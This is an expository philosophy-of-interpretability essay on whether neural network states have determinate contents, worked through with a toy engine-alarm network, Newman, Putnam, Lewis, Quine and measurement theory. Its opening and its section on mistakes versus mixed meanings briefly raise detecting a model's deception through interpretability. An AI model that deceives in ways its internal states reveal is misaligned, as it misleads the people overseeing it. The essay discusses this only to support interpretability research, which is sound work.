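# Whether assigning representational content to neural networks can be non-arbitrary

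## Internal states, what they stand for, and three senses of arbitrary

An artificial neural network is a program that uses many simple units to turn numbers into other numbers. Researchers who look inside one often say that a unit, or a pattern across many units, represents something, such as an edge in a photograph, a dog's head or the language of a text. A content assignment is a rule that pairs each such internal state with the thing it stands for. Philosophers have argued for decades about what could make such a rule correct for brains, and the same question now arises for machines, where the answer matters in practice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that researchers will detect deception from a model's internal states when its behaviour shows no sign of it. If researchers are free to choose what those states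 mean, finding no deception offers little reassurance.

### What a neural network computes

The input to a network is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A unit (or neuron) multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation:

$$y = \phi\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

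Here the $x_i$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_i$ the weights, $b$ the bias and $\phi$ the fixed function. A common choice for $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. *VERaiPHY* (2026) points out that if $\phi$ were linear, a stack of layers could do no more than a single linear layer.

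A network that controls an engine alarm can be small enough to check by hand. A sensor gives $V = 0.05T$ volts when the engine is at $T$ degrees Celsius. One hidden ReLU unit receives this voltage with a weight of 0.2 and a bias of −0.2, so its activation is $a = \max(0, 0.2V - 0.2) = \max(0, 0.01T - 0.2)$. The alarm sounds when the network's output, $10a - 7$, is above zero, which happens when the engine is above 90 degrees.

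| Engine temperature | Voltage | Activation | Output | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 0.5 | 0 | −7 | silent |
| 60 °C | 3.0 | 0.4 | −3 | silent |
| 90 °C | 4.5 | 0.7 | 0 | silent |
| 100 °C | 5.0 | 0.8 | 1 | sounds |

An engineer could set these weights by hand, but nobody can do that for a network with millions of weights, so training finds them instead. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts every weight and bias slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Growing Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this often finds good settings but is not guaranteed to find the best ones. Suppose the alarm had started with a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.2. An engine at 100 degrees would then give an activation of 0.3 and an output of −4. If the wanted output is 1, the squared error is 25. Raising the weight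 lowers the error, which reaches zero for this example at 0.2.

The loss in that example compares an output with the number 1. Somebody had to decide that a hot engine should set off the alarm, so the target outputs reflect a human purpose. But nobody specified what the hidden unit should stand for, so whatever a researcher later says it represents is an interpretation.

### Vehicle, content and error

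Researchers often start interpreting a unit by searching for inputs that raise its activation. In image networks, units in early hidden layers may respond to edges or colour gradients and units in deeper layers to textures or parts of objects, and researchers label them accordingly. What such a label implies depends on how "representation" is defined. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that engineers use the word for any internal encoding that a model can operate on, whereas philosophers require a state both to correlate with what it represents and to play the right role in the system. Williams and colleagues use the word in the philosophers' sense, for internal components whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour.

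The vehicle of a representation is the internal state or structure that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrates the difference in *Experience as Representation* with a book that tells a story about dragons. The dragons are in the story and the story is in the book, but there are no dragons in the book, because the book contains only the vehicle. Interpretability researchers have tended to conflate the two under the word "feature". The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from a single influential paper, in which features are sometimes parts of the network, connected by weights, and sometimes parts of the picture, such as the heads of dogs.

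Separating vehicle from content lets us ask which part of the network carries the content and, separately, what that content is. The vehicle may be a single unit or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed mixture of many units' activations. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that one network can contain several kinds of vehicle, and distinguishes contents stored in the weights from contents carried by the activations. Even the engine alarm shows this distinction to a small degree, because the figure of 90 degrees follows from the weights and biases together and doesn't appear in any activation.

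The content is what the vehicle stands for, and in the alarm it is harder to identify than the vehicle, which is plainly the activation $a$. The activation might represent the temperature of the engine or the voltage on the wire, which is the network's only input. It might also represent danger, since the network uses it only to sound a warning. Examining the unit more closely will not settle which it represents. Dretske compares looking for content in a vehicle to inspecting a book in a language one cannot read, where one can see every mark but cannot follow the story.

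The three candidates differ in when they would make the unit wrong. A vehicle misrepresents when it occurs but its content does not obtain, as when Dretske's broken speedometer shows 100 miles per hour and nothing is going that fast. Suppose a short circuit puts 4.75 volts on the alarm's wire while the engine is at 60 degrees. The activation is 0.75, the output is 0.5, and the alarm sounds. The unit is wrong if it represents temperature, because 0.75 corresponds to 95 degrees, but correct if it represents voltage. Now suppose the alarm has a working sensor and is in a racing engine that runs safely at 95 degrees. The unit is then correct if it represents temperature or voltage, but wrong if it represents danger.

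Philosophers emphasize error because a state that cannot be wrong represents nothing definite. The standard example is someone who sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. If a state represents whatever reliably causes it, then the state caused by the cow meant "horse, or cow at night" rather than "horse". *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* concludes that the state was therefore correct, since the thing outside is a horse or a cow at night. Every further mistake can be added to the content in the same way. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. The alarm's unit could likewise represent "95 degrees, or a short circuit", and would then have made no mistake. If a state's content includes everything that could cause it, calling it a representation adds nothing to saying that it has causes.

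Landau and Keren also take a second difficulty from Fodor. A dog produces a brain state by way of the light it reflects and the image on the retina, and correlation gives no reason to count the dog, rather than the light or the image, as what the state represents. In the alarm, the activation follows the voltage more closely than it follows the temperature, as the short circuit shows. Anyone who assigns content by the tighter correlation must say that the activation represents the voltage, and then explain why it does not represent the weighted sum inside the unit, which is one step closer to the activation.

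Researchers disagree about how much error a system must be capable of. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) requires that the mismatch count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. The alarm does badly by that standard because nothing in it responds to having sounded for no reason. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) accepts the bare informational sense of "representation" as legitimate for some research, but acknowledges that this sense leaves no room for misrepresentation and gives no single answer about content. In that sense, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one simultaneously represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and an element of a texture.

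Researchers mainly use two tools, probes and interventions, to test a claim about what an internal state represents. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about the property in a form such a model can read, but the network may not use that information. In an intervention, researchers set an internal state and observe what changes downstream. If the output changes, the network uses that state.

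Baker and colleagues note that neuroscientists take the brain area MT to represent motion partly because of evidence of the second kind, namely that intervening on the area changes a monkey's judgement of which way a field of dots is moving.

Neither tool, in its simplest form, settles what the unit in the alarm represents. Above 20 degrees, one probe can recover the temperature from the activation as $100a + 20$. Another can recover the voltage as $5a + 1$, and a third can tell whether the engine has passed the danger point by checking whether $a$ exceeds 0.7. All three are perfectly accurate on a working car. Setting $a$ to 0.8 by hand makes the alarm sound over a cold engine. This shows that the unit affects the alarm, but the same result would follow whichever of the three the unit represents.

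### Three charges in one word

A critic may say that the choice between temperature, voltage and danger in this example is arbitrary. A sweeping version of this objection, which *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) traces to the philosopher John Searle, is that meaning depends entirely on an external decoder. But "arbitrary" can mean at least three things, and a good reply to the objection in one sense may not answer it in another.

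Calling an assignment of content arbitrary can mean that it is a convention, a choice between equivalent descriptions. If one researcher writes that an activation of 0.7 stands for 90 degrees Celsius and another writes that it stands for 194 degrees Fahrenheit, they do not disagree. Norton's *Einstein for Everyone* contrasts the length of the mile with the height of Everest. People defined the statute mile as 5,280 feet and could have chosen another length, as the longer nautical mile shows, but surveyors had to discover the height of the mountain. The objection does little harm when the choice really is a convention, because the researcher can concede the choice of scale and claim only what all the equivalent descriptions have in common. If the choice is not a convention, the researcher can answer the objection by giving a circumstance in which one description is true and the other is not.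 The short circuit is such a circumstance for temperature and voltage, as is the racing engine for temperature and danger.

This reply depends on a view about which descriptions are equivalent. Dewar (2023), in *Equivalence and Convention*, proposes that a statement is a convention, relative to a theory, if adding it yields no new conclusions of the kind that hold alike in all the theory's equivalent models. Whether a statement counts as a convention can therefore depend on the standard of equivalence. In a working car, 60 degrees and 3 volts always occur together, so "temperature" and "voltage" count as equivalent if we compare descriptions only across working cars. Dewar is inclined to regard the choice of standard as itself a convention, defended by its usefulness. That may be right, but the narrow standard seems a poor choice for content because it excludes broken sensors, which are the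 cases that show the difference between being right and being wrong.

The critic may instead mean that the available evidence does not settle which assignment is right, though there may be a fact about it. This is underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. That rules out six oranges, but the person could have bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. The bag has definite contents, and looking inside would settle the question. Similarly, a researcher can answer this charge with an observation on which the rival assignments disagree. The encyclopedia distinguishes choices that present evidence leaves open from those that all possible evidence would leave open. In the second case no such observation exists, so the researcher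 cannot find out which assignment is right.

This charge has less force for artificial networks than for brains in one respect. Baker and colleagues count the difficulty of isolating a particular state's causal role among the main limits on the study of brains, but a researcher with access to a network can record and overwrite any activation. In the alarm, the whole mechanism is known: the sensor's formula, both weights and both biases. If evidence is still missing, it must concern something else, such as why someone fitted the sensor or which examples shaped the weights. Theories of content differ on whether such facts bear on content.

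If somebody collects all of that as well and the rival assignments still stand, the charge is indeterminacy, the claim that no fact of any kind settles which assignment is right. Its best-known defender is W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" both fit every occasion on which the speaker would assent to the word, since the one is never present without the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's scepticism as "not epistemological but constitutive", because there is no determinate meaning for the linguist to find. Noam Chomsky objected that this was only the underdetermination found in every science. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction, because the rival translations would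 remain even if we chose a complete theory of nature and let it fix every physical fact.

The argument needs the premise that where physical facts don't determine what something means, there is no fact about what it means. Quine also took the relevant physical facts to be facts about observable behaviour, but someone who accepts the premise can reject that restriction. A network's weights, internal causes and training history might distinguish contents that its behaviour does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he thought that the indeterminacy of what single terms refer to had a trivial proof, but came to call the indeterminacy of whole sentences a conjecture.

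More data of the same kind cannot answer a charge of indeterminacy, because the charge is that content would remain undetermined even given all such data. An answer has to name a kind of fact that fixes content, give a reason for thinking that it does, and show that in the network at hand it favours one candidate over the others. It need not rule out every alternative. Even if there is no fact about whether the alarm's unit represents the temperature of the engine block or of the coolant, there could still be a fact that it represents a temperature and not a voltage. Someone who denies even that has to explain why a driver says the alarm is mistaken when a shorted wire sets it off and the engine is cool. The most likely explanation is that the alarm is mistaken only relative to what the driver wanted from it.

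## Why many assignments of content fit the same network

Anyone who thinks the alarm's unit represents temperature cannot appeal to the driver's purpose, so they need some other fact that favours temperature over its rivals. Philosophers have looked for such a fact in the relations among a system's internal states, in the causes of those states and in the behaviour they produce. The main sceptical arguments are meant to show that several incompatible assignments of content fit whichever of these we choose.

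### Relations among internal states

Higher activations in the alarm go with higher engine temperatures, which might seem to be a reason to say that the activations represent temperatures. An assignment in which relations among the vehicles (here, the activations) mirror relations among the contents (the temperatures) is called a structure-preserving map.

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, showed how little we learn from the existence of such a map. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman counted two systems as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each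 other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

Newman argues from a premise that Russell accepted, that any set of pairs counts as a relation. If a collection has as many members as a structured system, we can always pair the members of the two one to one and count two things in the collection as related whenever their partners are. So if we know only that some relation or other gives a collection a certain structure, we know nothing about the collection except how many members it has.

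The alarm shows what this means for content. Here are two ways of assigning temperatures to three of its activations:

| Activation | Ordinary assignment | Rival assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60 °C | 100 °C |
| 0.7 | 90 °C | 60 °C |
| 0.8 | 100 °C | 90 °C |

The rival assignment gets the order of temperatures wrong, but it mirrors another relation as perfectly as the ordinary assignment mirrors "hotter". We can call this relation "hotter\*", which 90 degrees bears to 60 and to 100, and 60 bears to 100. Three activations and three temperatures allow six one-to-one assignments, and we can define a relation like this for each of them. Ten vehicles and ten contents allow 10! = 3,628,800. Requiring only shared structure excludes none of these assignments. It excludes only cases where the number of vehicles differs from the number of contents.

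The result changes if we specify which relation the assignment has to mirror. Only one of the six assignments puts the three temperatures in their real order. But if the structure is symmetrical, several assignments still fit. Newman describes four people, A, B, C and D, where A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A and nobody knows anyone else. There are 24 ways to place them at four dots on a circle, and 8 of these put every pair of acquaintances side by side, because any of the four can go at the top and the rest can follow in either direction.

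Newman doubted that Russell could specify the relation. Excluding "fictitious" relations, whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between, would not solve the problem, because a relation that looks fictitious can match a real one. Suppose four events are named a, α, β and γ, and a relation links a to each of the others and links nothing else. It looks like an arbitrary list of pairs, but "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation that links exactly those pairs. Russell would then have to say that some relations are important and others trivial. Newman thought Russell had no basis for saying so, because by Russell's own account we know nothing about the relations except which things they link.

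Interpretability researchers are better placed than Russell because they know what heat is and can say that "hotter than" is the relation they mean. They still need to explain why the network's states represent by mirroring that relation rather than "hotter\*". Newman's argument therefore supports a charge of underdetermination against anyone who knows only the pattern among a network's states. It supports indeterminacy only if we also assume that this pattern is all that fixes content. It does not support the charge of convention, because someone who reads an activation of 0.8 as 90 degrees and someone who reads it as 100 degrees disagree about the engine.

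Hilary Putnam used a similar construction against a view about words. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, drew on results in mathematical logic, but the simplest version of the argument, as Button, in *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, explains, needs only a permutation, which is a rearrangement of the objects in the world. Suppose that somebody's whole theory is "Rex is a dog" and "Tom is a cat", and that both sentences are true. Now let "Rex" refer to Tom and "Tom" to Rex, and let "dog" apply to cats and "cat" to dogs. Both sentences are still true. In general, let $h$ be any permutation. If a name referred to $x$, let it now refer to $h(x)$, and if a predicate applied to the things in a set $S$, let it now apply to the things in $h(S)$. Then

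$$x \in S \quad \text{if and only if} \quad h(x) \in h(S),$$

and every sentence keeps its truth value. If the truth of our theory is the only thing that constrains what our words refer to, nothing makes "cat" refer to cats and not, say, to cherries.

Putnam did not accept that conclusion. Button describes the argument as a threat to metaphysical realists, who hold that the world is the way it is independently of how we think about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* presents it as a dilemma in which realists must say either that a theory could pass every conceivable test and still be false, or that the reference of words like "cat" is massively indeterminate. David Lewis, a realist, rejects the argument's premise in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He credits Newman with anticipating the argument and takes it to prove that something besides the truth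 of our theories constrains reference. That seems right for words, but it leaves open what the constraint is and whether it applies to a network.

### Behaviour and compensating changes

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argues that the typical causes and effects of mental states are not enough to determine their content. A state that represents a round object should typically arise when something round is in view, and an intention to raise one's hand should typically make the hand go up. But an assignment of content can meet these constraints and still be wrong, because a wrong content for one state can make up for a wrong content for another.

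In Lewis's simplified model, one function gives the probability an agent assigns to each possible world (a complete way things might be), and another gives the value the agent places on that world. The functions fit the agent if, whatever its evidence, it does what has the highest expected value according to them. Two worlds can be alike in the agent's evidence and behaviour, while everything out of its sight is pleasant in one and horrible in the other. A sensible interpretation might give the pleasant world a probability of 0.09 and a value of 10, and the horrible one a probability of 0.01 and a value of 0. Together they add 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9 to the agent's expected value. If we swap the numbers, so that the horrible world gets 0.09 and 10, the sum is still 0.9 and the total probability is still 0.1. The new interpretation makes the same behaviour rational, but it describes someone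 who thinks the horrible world more likely and prefers it.

Behavioural tests can't separate these interpretations, because Lewis chose the worlds so that evidence and behaviour are the same in both. Looking inside the agent doesn't obviously help, since Lewis already grants the interpreter full knowledge of how the internal states cause one another. If these causal roles are all that fixes content, the argument shows that content is indeterminate.

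Quine's argument about translation in *Word and Object* also relies on compensating changes. A linguist who wonders whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part" might point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A speaker who says yes seems to mean the whole animal. But the linguist has to ask this in the speaker's language, using an expression already translated as "the same as". If that expression instead means "part of the same animal as", a speaker who means "undetached rabbit part" will also say yes. Quine claims that a translator can always offset evidence against one translation by changing others in this way. If only behaviour fixes meaning, as he held, then no fact makes one of the translations right.

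The same kind of reinterpretation works for a network that counts dogs. Suppose one direction responds to dogs and a later unit outputs 2 for a picture of two dogs. Someone who says the direction represents undetached dog parts can add that the later unit counts the animals those parts belong to. Like Putnam's argument, this one concludes that content is indeterminate, but it leaves much less undetermined. Wherever there is an undetached dog part there is a dog, so a researcher who cannot choose between the two readings still knows that the network has detected a dog and not a cherry.

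### Too many causes

Dogs normally set off the state we call a dog detector and cherries don't, which is a good reason to look to causes for content. But a state has many causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists some of the things besides dogs that could produce the brain state for "dog": a fox in poor light, a dose of LSD, an electrode, or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?"

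If everything that causes a state counts towards its content, the disjunction problem returns, and the state represents "dog, or fox in poor light, or LSD" and so on. This also leaves open whether the state represents the dog, the light reflected from it or the retinal image, which is the distance problem.

We can compare three contents for an activation above 0.7 in the alarm: that the engine is above 90 degrees, that the engine is above 90 degrees or the sensor is faulty, and that the wire carries more than 4.5 volts. Under each assignment, an activation of 0.7 or less represents that the condition does not hold. For simplicity, we count the short circuit from the earlier example as a sensor fault.

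| Situation | Activation | Hot engine | Hot engine or faulty sensor | High voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working sensor, engine at 100 °C | 0.8 | right | right | right |
| Short circuit gives 4.75 V, engine at 60 °C | 0.75 | wrong | right | right |
| Dead sensor gives 0 V, engine at 100 °C | 0 | wrong | wrong | right |

If "or the sensor is faulty" is added to the content, the false alarm no longer counts as an error, but the missed alarm still does. For neither to count, the content would have to be "the engine is above 90 degrees and the sensor works, or a fault puts more than 4.5 volts on the wire". That condition holds exactly when the voltage is high, so in this network, adding disjuncts until the unit never makes an error produces a long description of the voltage. Both problems lead towards assigning the unit whatever lies closest to it as its content.

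One response is to count only causes that operate in normal conditions. A short circuit is not normal, so on this view the unit represents a hot engine and is wrong when a short circuit sets it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains several difficulties with this view, all of which arise for the alarm. High voltage in the wire also causes the activation in normal conditions, so the restriction gives no reason to choose the hot engine over the high voltage as the content. The content might also include the conditions themselves, so that the unit represents "hot engine with a working sensor". And even if the unit represents a hot engine while the sensor works, a further argument is needed to show that it still does when the sensor fails, which is the only time it could be wrong about the engine. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers have not agreed on how to pick out the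 causes that determine content.

Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, proposes combining causes with structure. On this view, a state's causal history determines which thing it is about, and shared structure determines what it represents about that thing. The alarm's unit would be about this particular engine because this engine affects it, and the unit's place in the order of activations would represent how hot the engine is. This rules out permutations that make the unit about cherries. But the wire is also in the causal history, and its voltages have the same order as the temperatures, so the proposal needs something more to explain why the unit is about the engine rather than the wire.

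These problems are cases of underdetermination if more evidence could settle them, and of indeterminacy if there is no fact to settle. If nobody has shown an image network a fox in poor light, we do not know whether its dog detector responds to one, but we can find out by showing it a few pictures. If it does respond, more pictures will not settle whether the response was a mistake. We already know every cause and effect in the alarm, so if causes alone fix content, there is no fact about which of the three contents is right.

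### A mistake or a mixed meaning

The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, between the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, raises the disjunction problem for interpretability researchers. Wentworth imagines a network that removes noise from pictures and has a direction for horses. Given a picture of a cow at night, the network misrepresents it as a horse and removes the noise as if the picture showed one. Interpretability researchers often look for a direction that is active if and only if a horse is involved. Wentworth points out that the network's real horse direction would fail this test, because it is sometimes active by mistake. It would look polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several different things. The correlations are the same whether the direction stands for "horse or cow at night" or stands for "horse" and is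 sometimes misapplied to cows.

Wentworth and Petersen suggest that the direction's function, meaning what training shaped it to do, could distinguish the two cases, though Wentworth does not commit to that answer. A commenter who rejects it offers a better-defined test, which is to ask what the observer expects to see when someone shines a flashlight on the animal. An observer who thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely may have the concept "horse or cow at night", while one who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong.

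This reply is strong because it locates the mistake in something the system itself does and needs no theory of purposes. In Wentworth's example, a researcher could test for a mistake by comparing the cleaned-up picture with a clear photograph of the same animal. But the network outputs pixel values, so the comparison only shows an error about the picture. A photograph of a realistic model horse would satisfy the same prediction as a photograph of a real horse, so the distance problem remains. The test also doesn't apply to systems that predict nothing, such as the engine alarm.

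Another commenter doubts that single components have simple meanings, because training optimises the performance of the whole network. Suppose one unit responds to horses and to cows at night, another to horses and submarines, and a third to horses and tarantula legs. If each picture shows one thing, all three units are active together only for horses, and the next layer can recognise horses perfectly by requiring all three. "Horse or submarine" is then a fair description of what the second unit contributes, and its response to a submarine is not an error. So a disjunctive reading is not always an excuse for error, and a researcher has to find out what later layers do with a unit before choosing the simpler label.

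A further comment argues that interpretability needs no single right semantics because it aims to account for a model's behaviour. That may be fair for predicting outputs, but it is less convincing for detecting deception. Suppose the horse direction is active and the network writes "horse" under a picture of a cow. If the direction represents a horse, the output is an honest mistake. If it represents "horse or cow at night", the output is more specific than the network's internal state supported.

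### Whether some contents are more natural than others

Lewis's own answer to Putnam is that some things and properties are more eligible than others to be what a word or thought is about. Most collections are gerrymandered, like Lewis's example of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Others, such as the collection of all silver things, follow real similarities in nature. For Lewis, other things being equal, the correct interpretation is the one that assigns the more natural referents. This rules out the rival assignment for the alarm, because "hotter than" is a real similarity among pairs of temperatures, whereas "hotter\*" is only a list of pairs.

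Naturalness comes in degrees. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2015) explains that Lewis measures it by the length of the shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, which he takes to be those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Eligibility then trades off against how well an interpretation fits. Lewis's example is "quaddition", an operation that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers is above some bound. The sums someone has done so far may fit both operations, but *New Work for a Theory of Universals* counts quaddition as "worse by a disjunction". The content "hot engine or faulty sensor" is worse than "hot engine" for the same reason.

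Putnam objects that stating any constraint on reference just adds sentences to our theory, and a permutation can reinterpret those sentences along with all the others. Lewis answers that an interpretation has to satisfy the constraint itself, not just make the sentences about it true. This seems correct, and especially clear for a network. The alarm contains no sentences about naturalness to reinterpret, so if naturalness constrains the content of its unit, it does so without the alarm having to represent naturalness.

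Even if we accept the naturalness constraint, it does not settle every case. Lewis concedes in a footnote that undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if they are less eligible at all, so Quine's argument still applies in its milder form. Naturalness also does not help much with the distance problem, because voltage, which is energy per unit of charge, is about as natural a physical quantity as temperature.

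More basically, the constraint itself needs a defence. Newman had already rejected something like it because he thought it absurd to treat "importance" as an unanalysable feature of the world. Lewis can reply that we learn from physics which properties are natural, but that does not explain why a word or an activation should represent the natural ones. His main argument is that our language plainly has a fairly determinate interpretation, so something must make it determinate, and naturalness is the best candidate. That premise is hard to deny for human language, but whether a neural network's states have determinate contents is the question in dispute, so we can't assume that they do and infer that naturalness must fix them.

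## How measurement theory separates fact from convention

Measurement raises a similar problem to interpreting a neural network. The number on a thermometer depends partly on how hot the object is and partly on the scale people chose. The representational theory of measurement separates the two. Psychologists and mathematicians developed it from about 1950, partly in reply to physicists who had concluded that psychology could not measure anything.

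### From rods to numbers

In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes start from what people can observe without numbers. If we lay rods $a$ and $b$ side by side with their left ends level, we can see which one sticks out on the right, and we write $a \succsim b$ when $a$ is at least as long as $b$. We can also lay them end to end to make a longer rod, written $a \circ b$. A collection of objects with observable relations like these is an empirical relational structure.

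Measuring the rods means finding a rule $f$ that gives each rod a positive number so that

$$f(a) \ge f(b) \ \text{ if and only if } \ a \succsim b, \qquad f(a \circ b) = f(a) + f(b).$$

Such a rule is a structure-preserving map. It can give two rods the same number, because different rods can be equally long.

A representation theorem states conditions under which a map like this exists. For rods, if $a$ is at least as long as $b$ and $b$ is at least as long as $c$, then $a$ must be at least as long as $c$. Adding the same rod to each of two others must not change which is longer. Enough copies of a short rod must together reach the length of any other rod. Luce and Suppes explain that these conditions, with a few more of this kind, guarantee that a suitable $f$ exists.

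A uniqueness theorem states how many such maps there are. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ both work and that rod $a$ is as long as $n$ copies of a rod $u$. Then $f(a) = n f(u)$ and $g(a) = n g(u)$, so

$$\frac{g(a)}{f(a)} = \frac{g(u)}{f(u)}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $a$, so $g$ is $f$ multiplied by a constant. The full proof extends this to rods that are not whole multiples of $u$. We can choose only the unit, such as metres or feet. Newman's objection does not apply here, because we chose the relations before we looked for a map.

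### Why 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30

The changes that a uniqueness theorem leaves open are the scale's admissible transformations. The psychologist S. S. Stevens used them to classify scales:

| Scale | Admissible transformations | Example | A kind of claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one replacement | numbers on football shirts | these are two different players |
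| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | this mineral is harder than that one |
| Interval | $x \mapsto ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | degrees Celsius | this difference is twice that one |
| Ratio | $x \mapsto ax$, with $a > 0$ | length in metres | this rod is twice as long as that one |
| Absolute | none | a count of people | there are seven people |

Celsius is an interval scale. We can compare differences between temperatures, but we can't add temperatures together as we can lengths. Any scale that preserves the comparisons of differences will do, so we are free to choose the unit and the zero. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes both, since we multiply by 9/5 and add 32. An engine at 60 °C has twice the Celsius number of one at 30 °C, but in Fahrenheit the numbers are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. "Twice as hot" is therefore not meaningful if all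 we have is an interval scale.

It is meaningful to say that one temperature difference is twice another. The rise from 30 to 60 °C is twice the rise from 15 to 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the first rise is from 86 to 140, or 54 degrees, and the second is from 59 to 86, or 27 degrees, so the first is still twice the second. Ratios of differences stay the same for any interval scale, because subtracting cancels the added constant $b$ and dividing cancels the multiplier $a$.

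The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* contrasts Celsius with the Kelvin scale, whose zero is not arbitrary. In kelvins the two engines are at about 333 and 303, so one is about 1.1 times as hot as the other. The ratio between their temperatures is therefore a fact, but the Celsius scale doesn't preserve enough structure to express it.

Luce and Suppes call a numerical statement invariant if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. This gives a test for separating fact from convention. If a claim is invariant, it is about the engine and not just about our choice of scale. False claims can also be invariant. For example, "An engine at 60 °C is colder than one at 30 °C" is false on every scale.

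It is easy to fail the test without noticing. Luce and Suppes give an example with two groups of three items on an ordinal scale. One group scores 1, 4 and 5, and the other scores 2, 3 and 6, so the second has the higher average. But only order matters on an ordinal scale, so we could just as well score the first group 1, 5 and 6 and the second 2, 2.1 and 6.1, which gives the first group the higher average. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, classes the leaderboards that rank AI models as ordinal. Averaging a model's positions on several leaderboards therefore assumes that the gap between first and second place equals the gap between ninth and tenth, an assumption the rankings don't support.

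### Changing the weights but not the function

Activations are numbers, so some of what they seem to show may depend on the choice of scale. We can test this by changing a network's weights without changing any of its outputs and seeing which facts about the activations change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many such changes. The simplest is to reorder the units of a hidden layer and move their weights with them. If the unit that responds to dogs moves from seventh place to third, it is no longer true that the seventh unit responds to dogs, but it is still true that some unit does.

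We can also rescale a ReLU unit by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$. As *ElliCE* (2026) shows, the two changes cancel. For a unit with one input $x$, incoming weight $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weight $v$,

$$\frac{v}{c}\max\big(0,\; c(wx + b)\big) = v\max(0,\; wx + b).$$

If we rescale the engine alarm's hidden unit with $c = 10$, its incoming weight goes from 0.2 to 2, its bias from −0.2 to −2 and its outgoing weight from 10 to 1:

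| Engine temperature | Original activation | Rescaled activation | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| 60 °C | 0.4 | 4 | −3 |
| 90 °C | 0.7 | 7 | 0 |
| 100 °C | 0.8 | 8 | 1 |

At 100 degrees the activation has gone from 0.8 to 8, but the output is still 1 and the alarm still sounds.

The choice of unit is the only freedom we have in setting the alarm's weights. The alarm's output stays at −7 up to 1 volt and then rises by 2 for every further volt. A network with one ReLU unit can do this only if the incoming weight $w$ is positive, the bias is $-w$ and the outgoing weight is $2/w$. Once we choose $w$, the other parameters are fixed. This small uniqueness theorem makes the activation a ratio scale, with a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit.

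The claim that the activation is above 0.5 when the engine is at 100 degrees thus depends partly on our choice of weights, whereas the claim that it is twice as high at 100 degrees as at 60 does not. Because the activation only starts to rise at 20 degrees, the second claim means that the engine is twice as far above 20 degrees (80 degrees above instead of 40), not that it is twice as hot. This is still true in Fahrenheit, where the two differences are 144 and 72.

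Rescaling a unit's activation is different from intervening on it. Luce and Suppes make a similar distinction with a cube whose sides are 4 yards long. We can turn the 4 into 12 by measuring in feet or by making each side three times as long. Intervening is like enlarging the cube. If a researcher sets the alarm's activation to 8 but leaves the outgoing weight at 10, the output is 73, as if the engine were at 820 degrees.

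Larger networks allow other changes. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer reads this list, called the residual stream, and adds to it. We can rotate the residual stream, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones, and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it so that the outputs stay the same. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, explains that the permitted rotations depend on how the model normalises the list between layers. Any rotation is allowed if the model only divides the list by its overall size. If the model also subtracts the list's average, the rotation must leave the direction in which all coordinates are equal unchanged.

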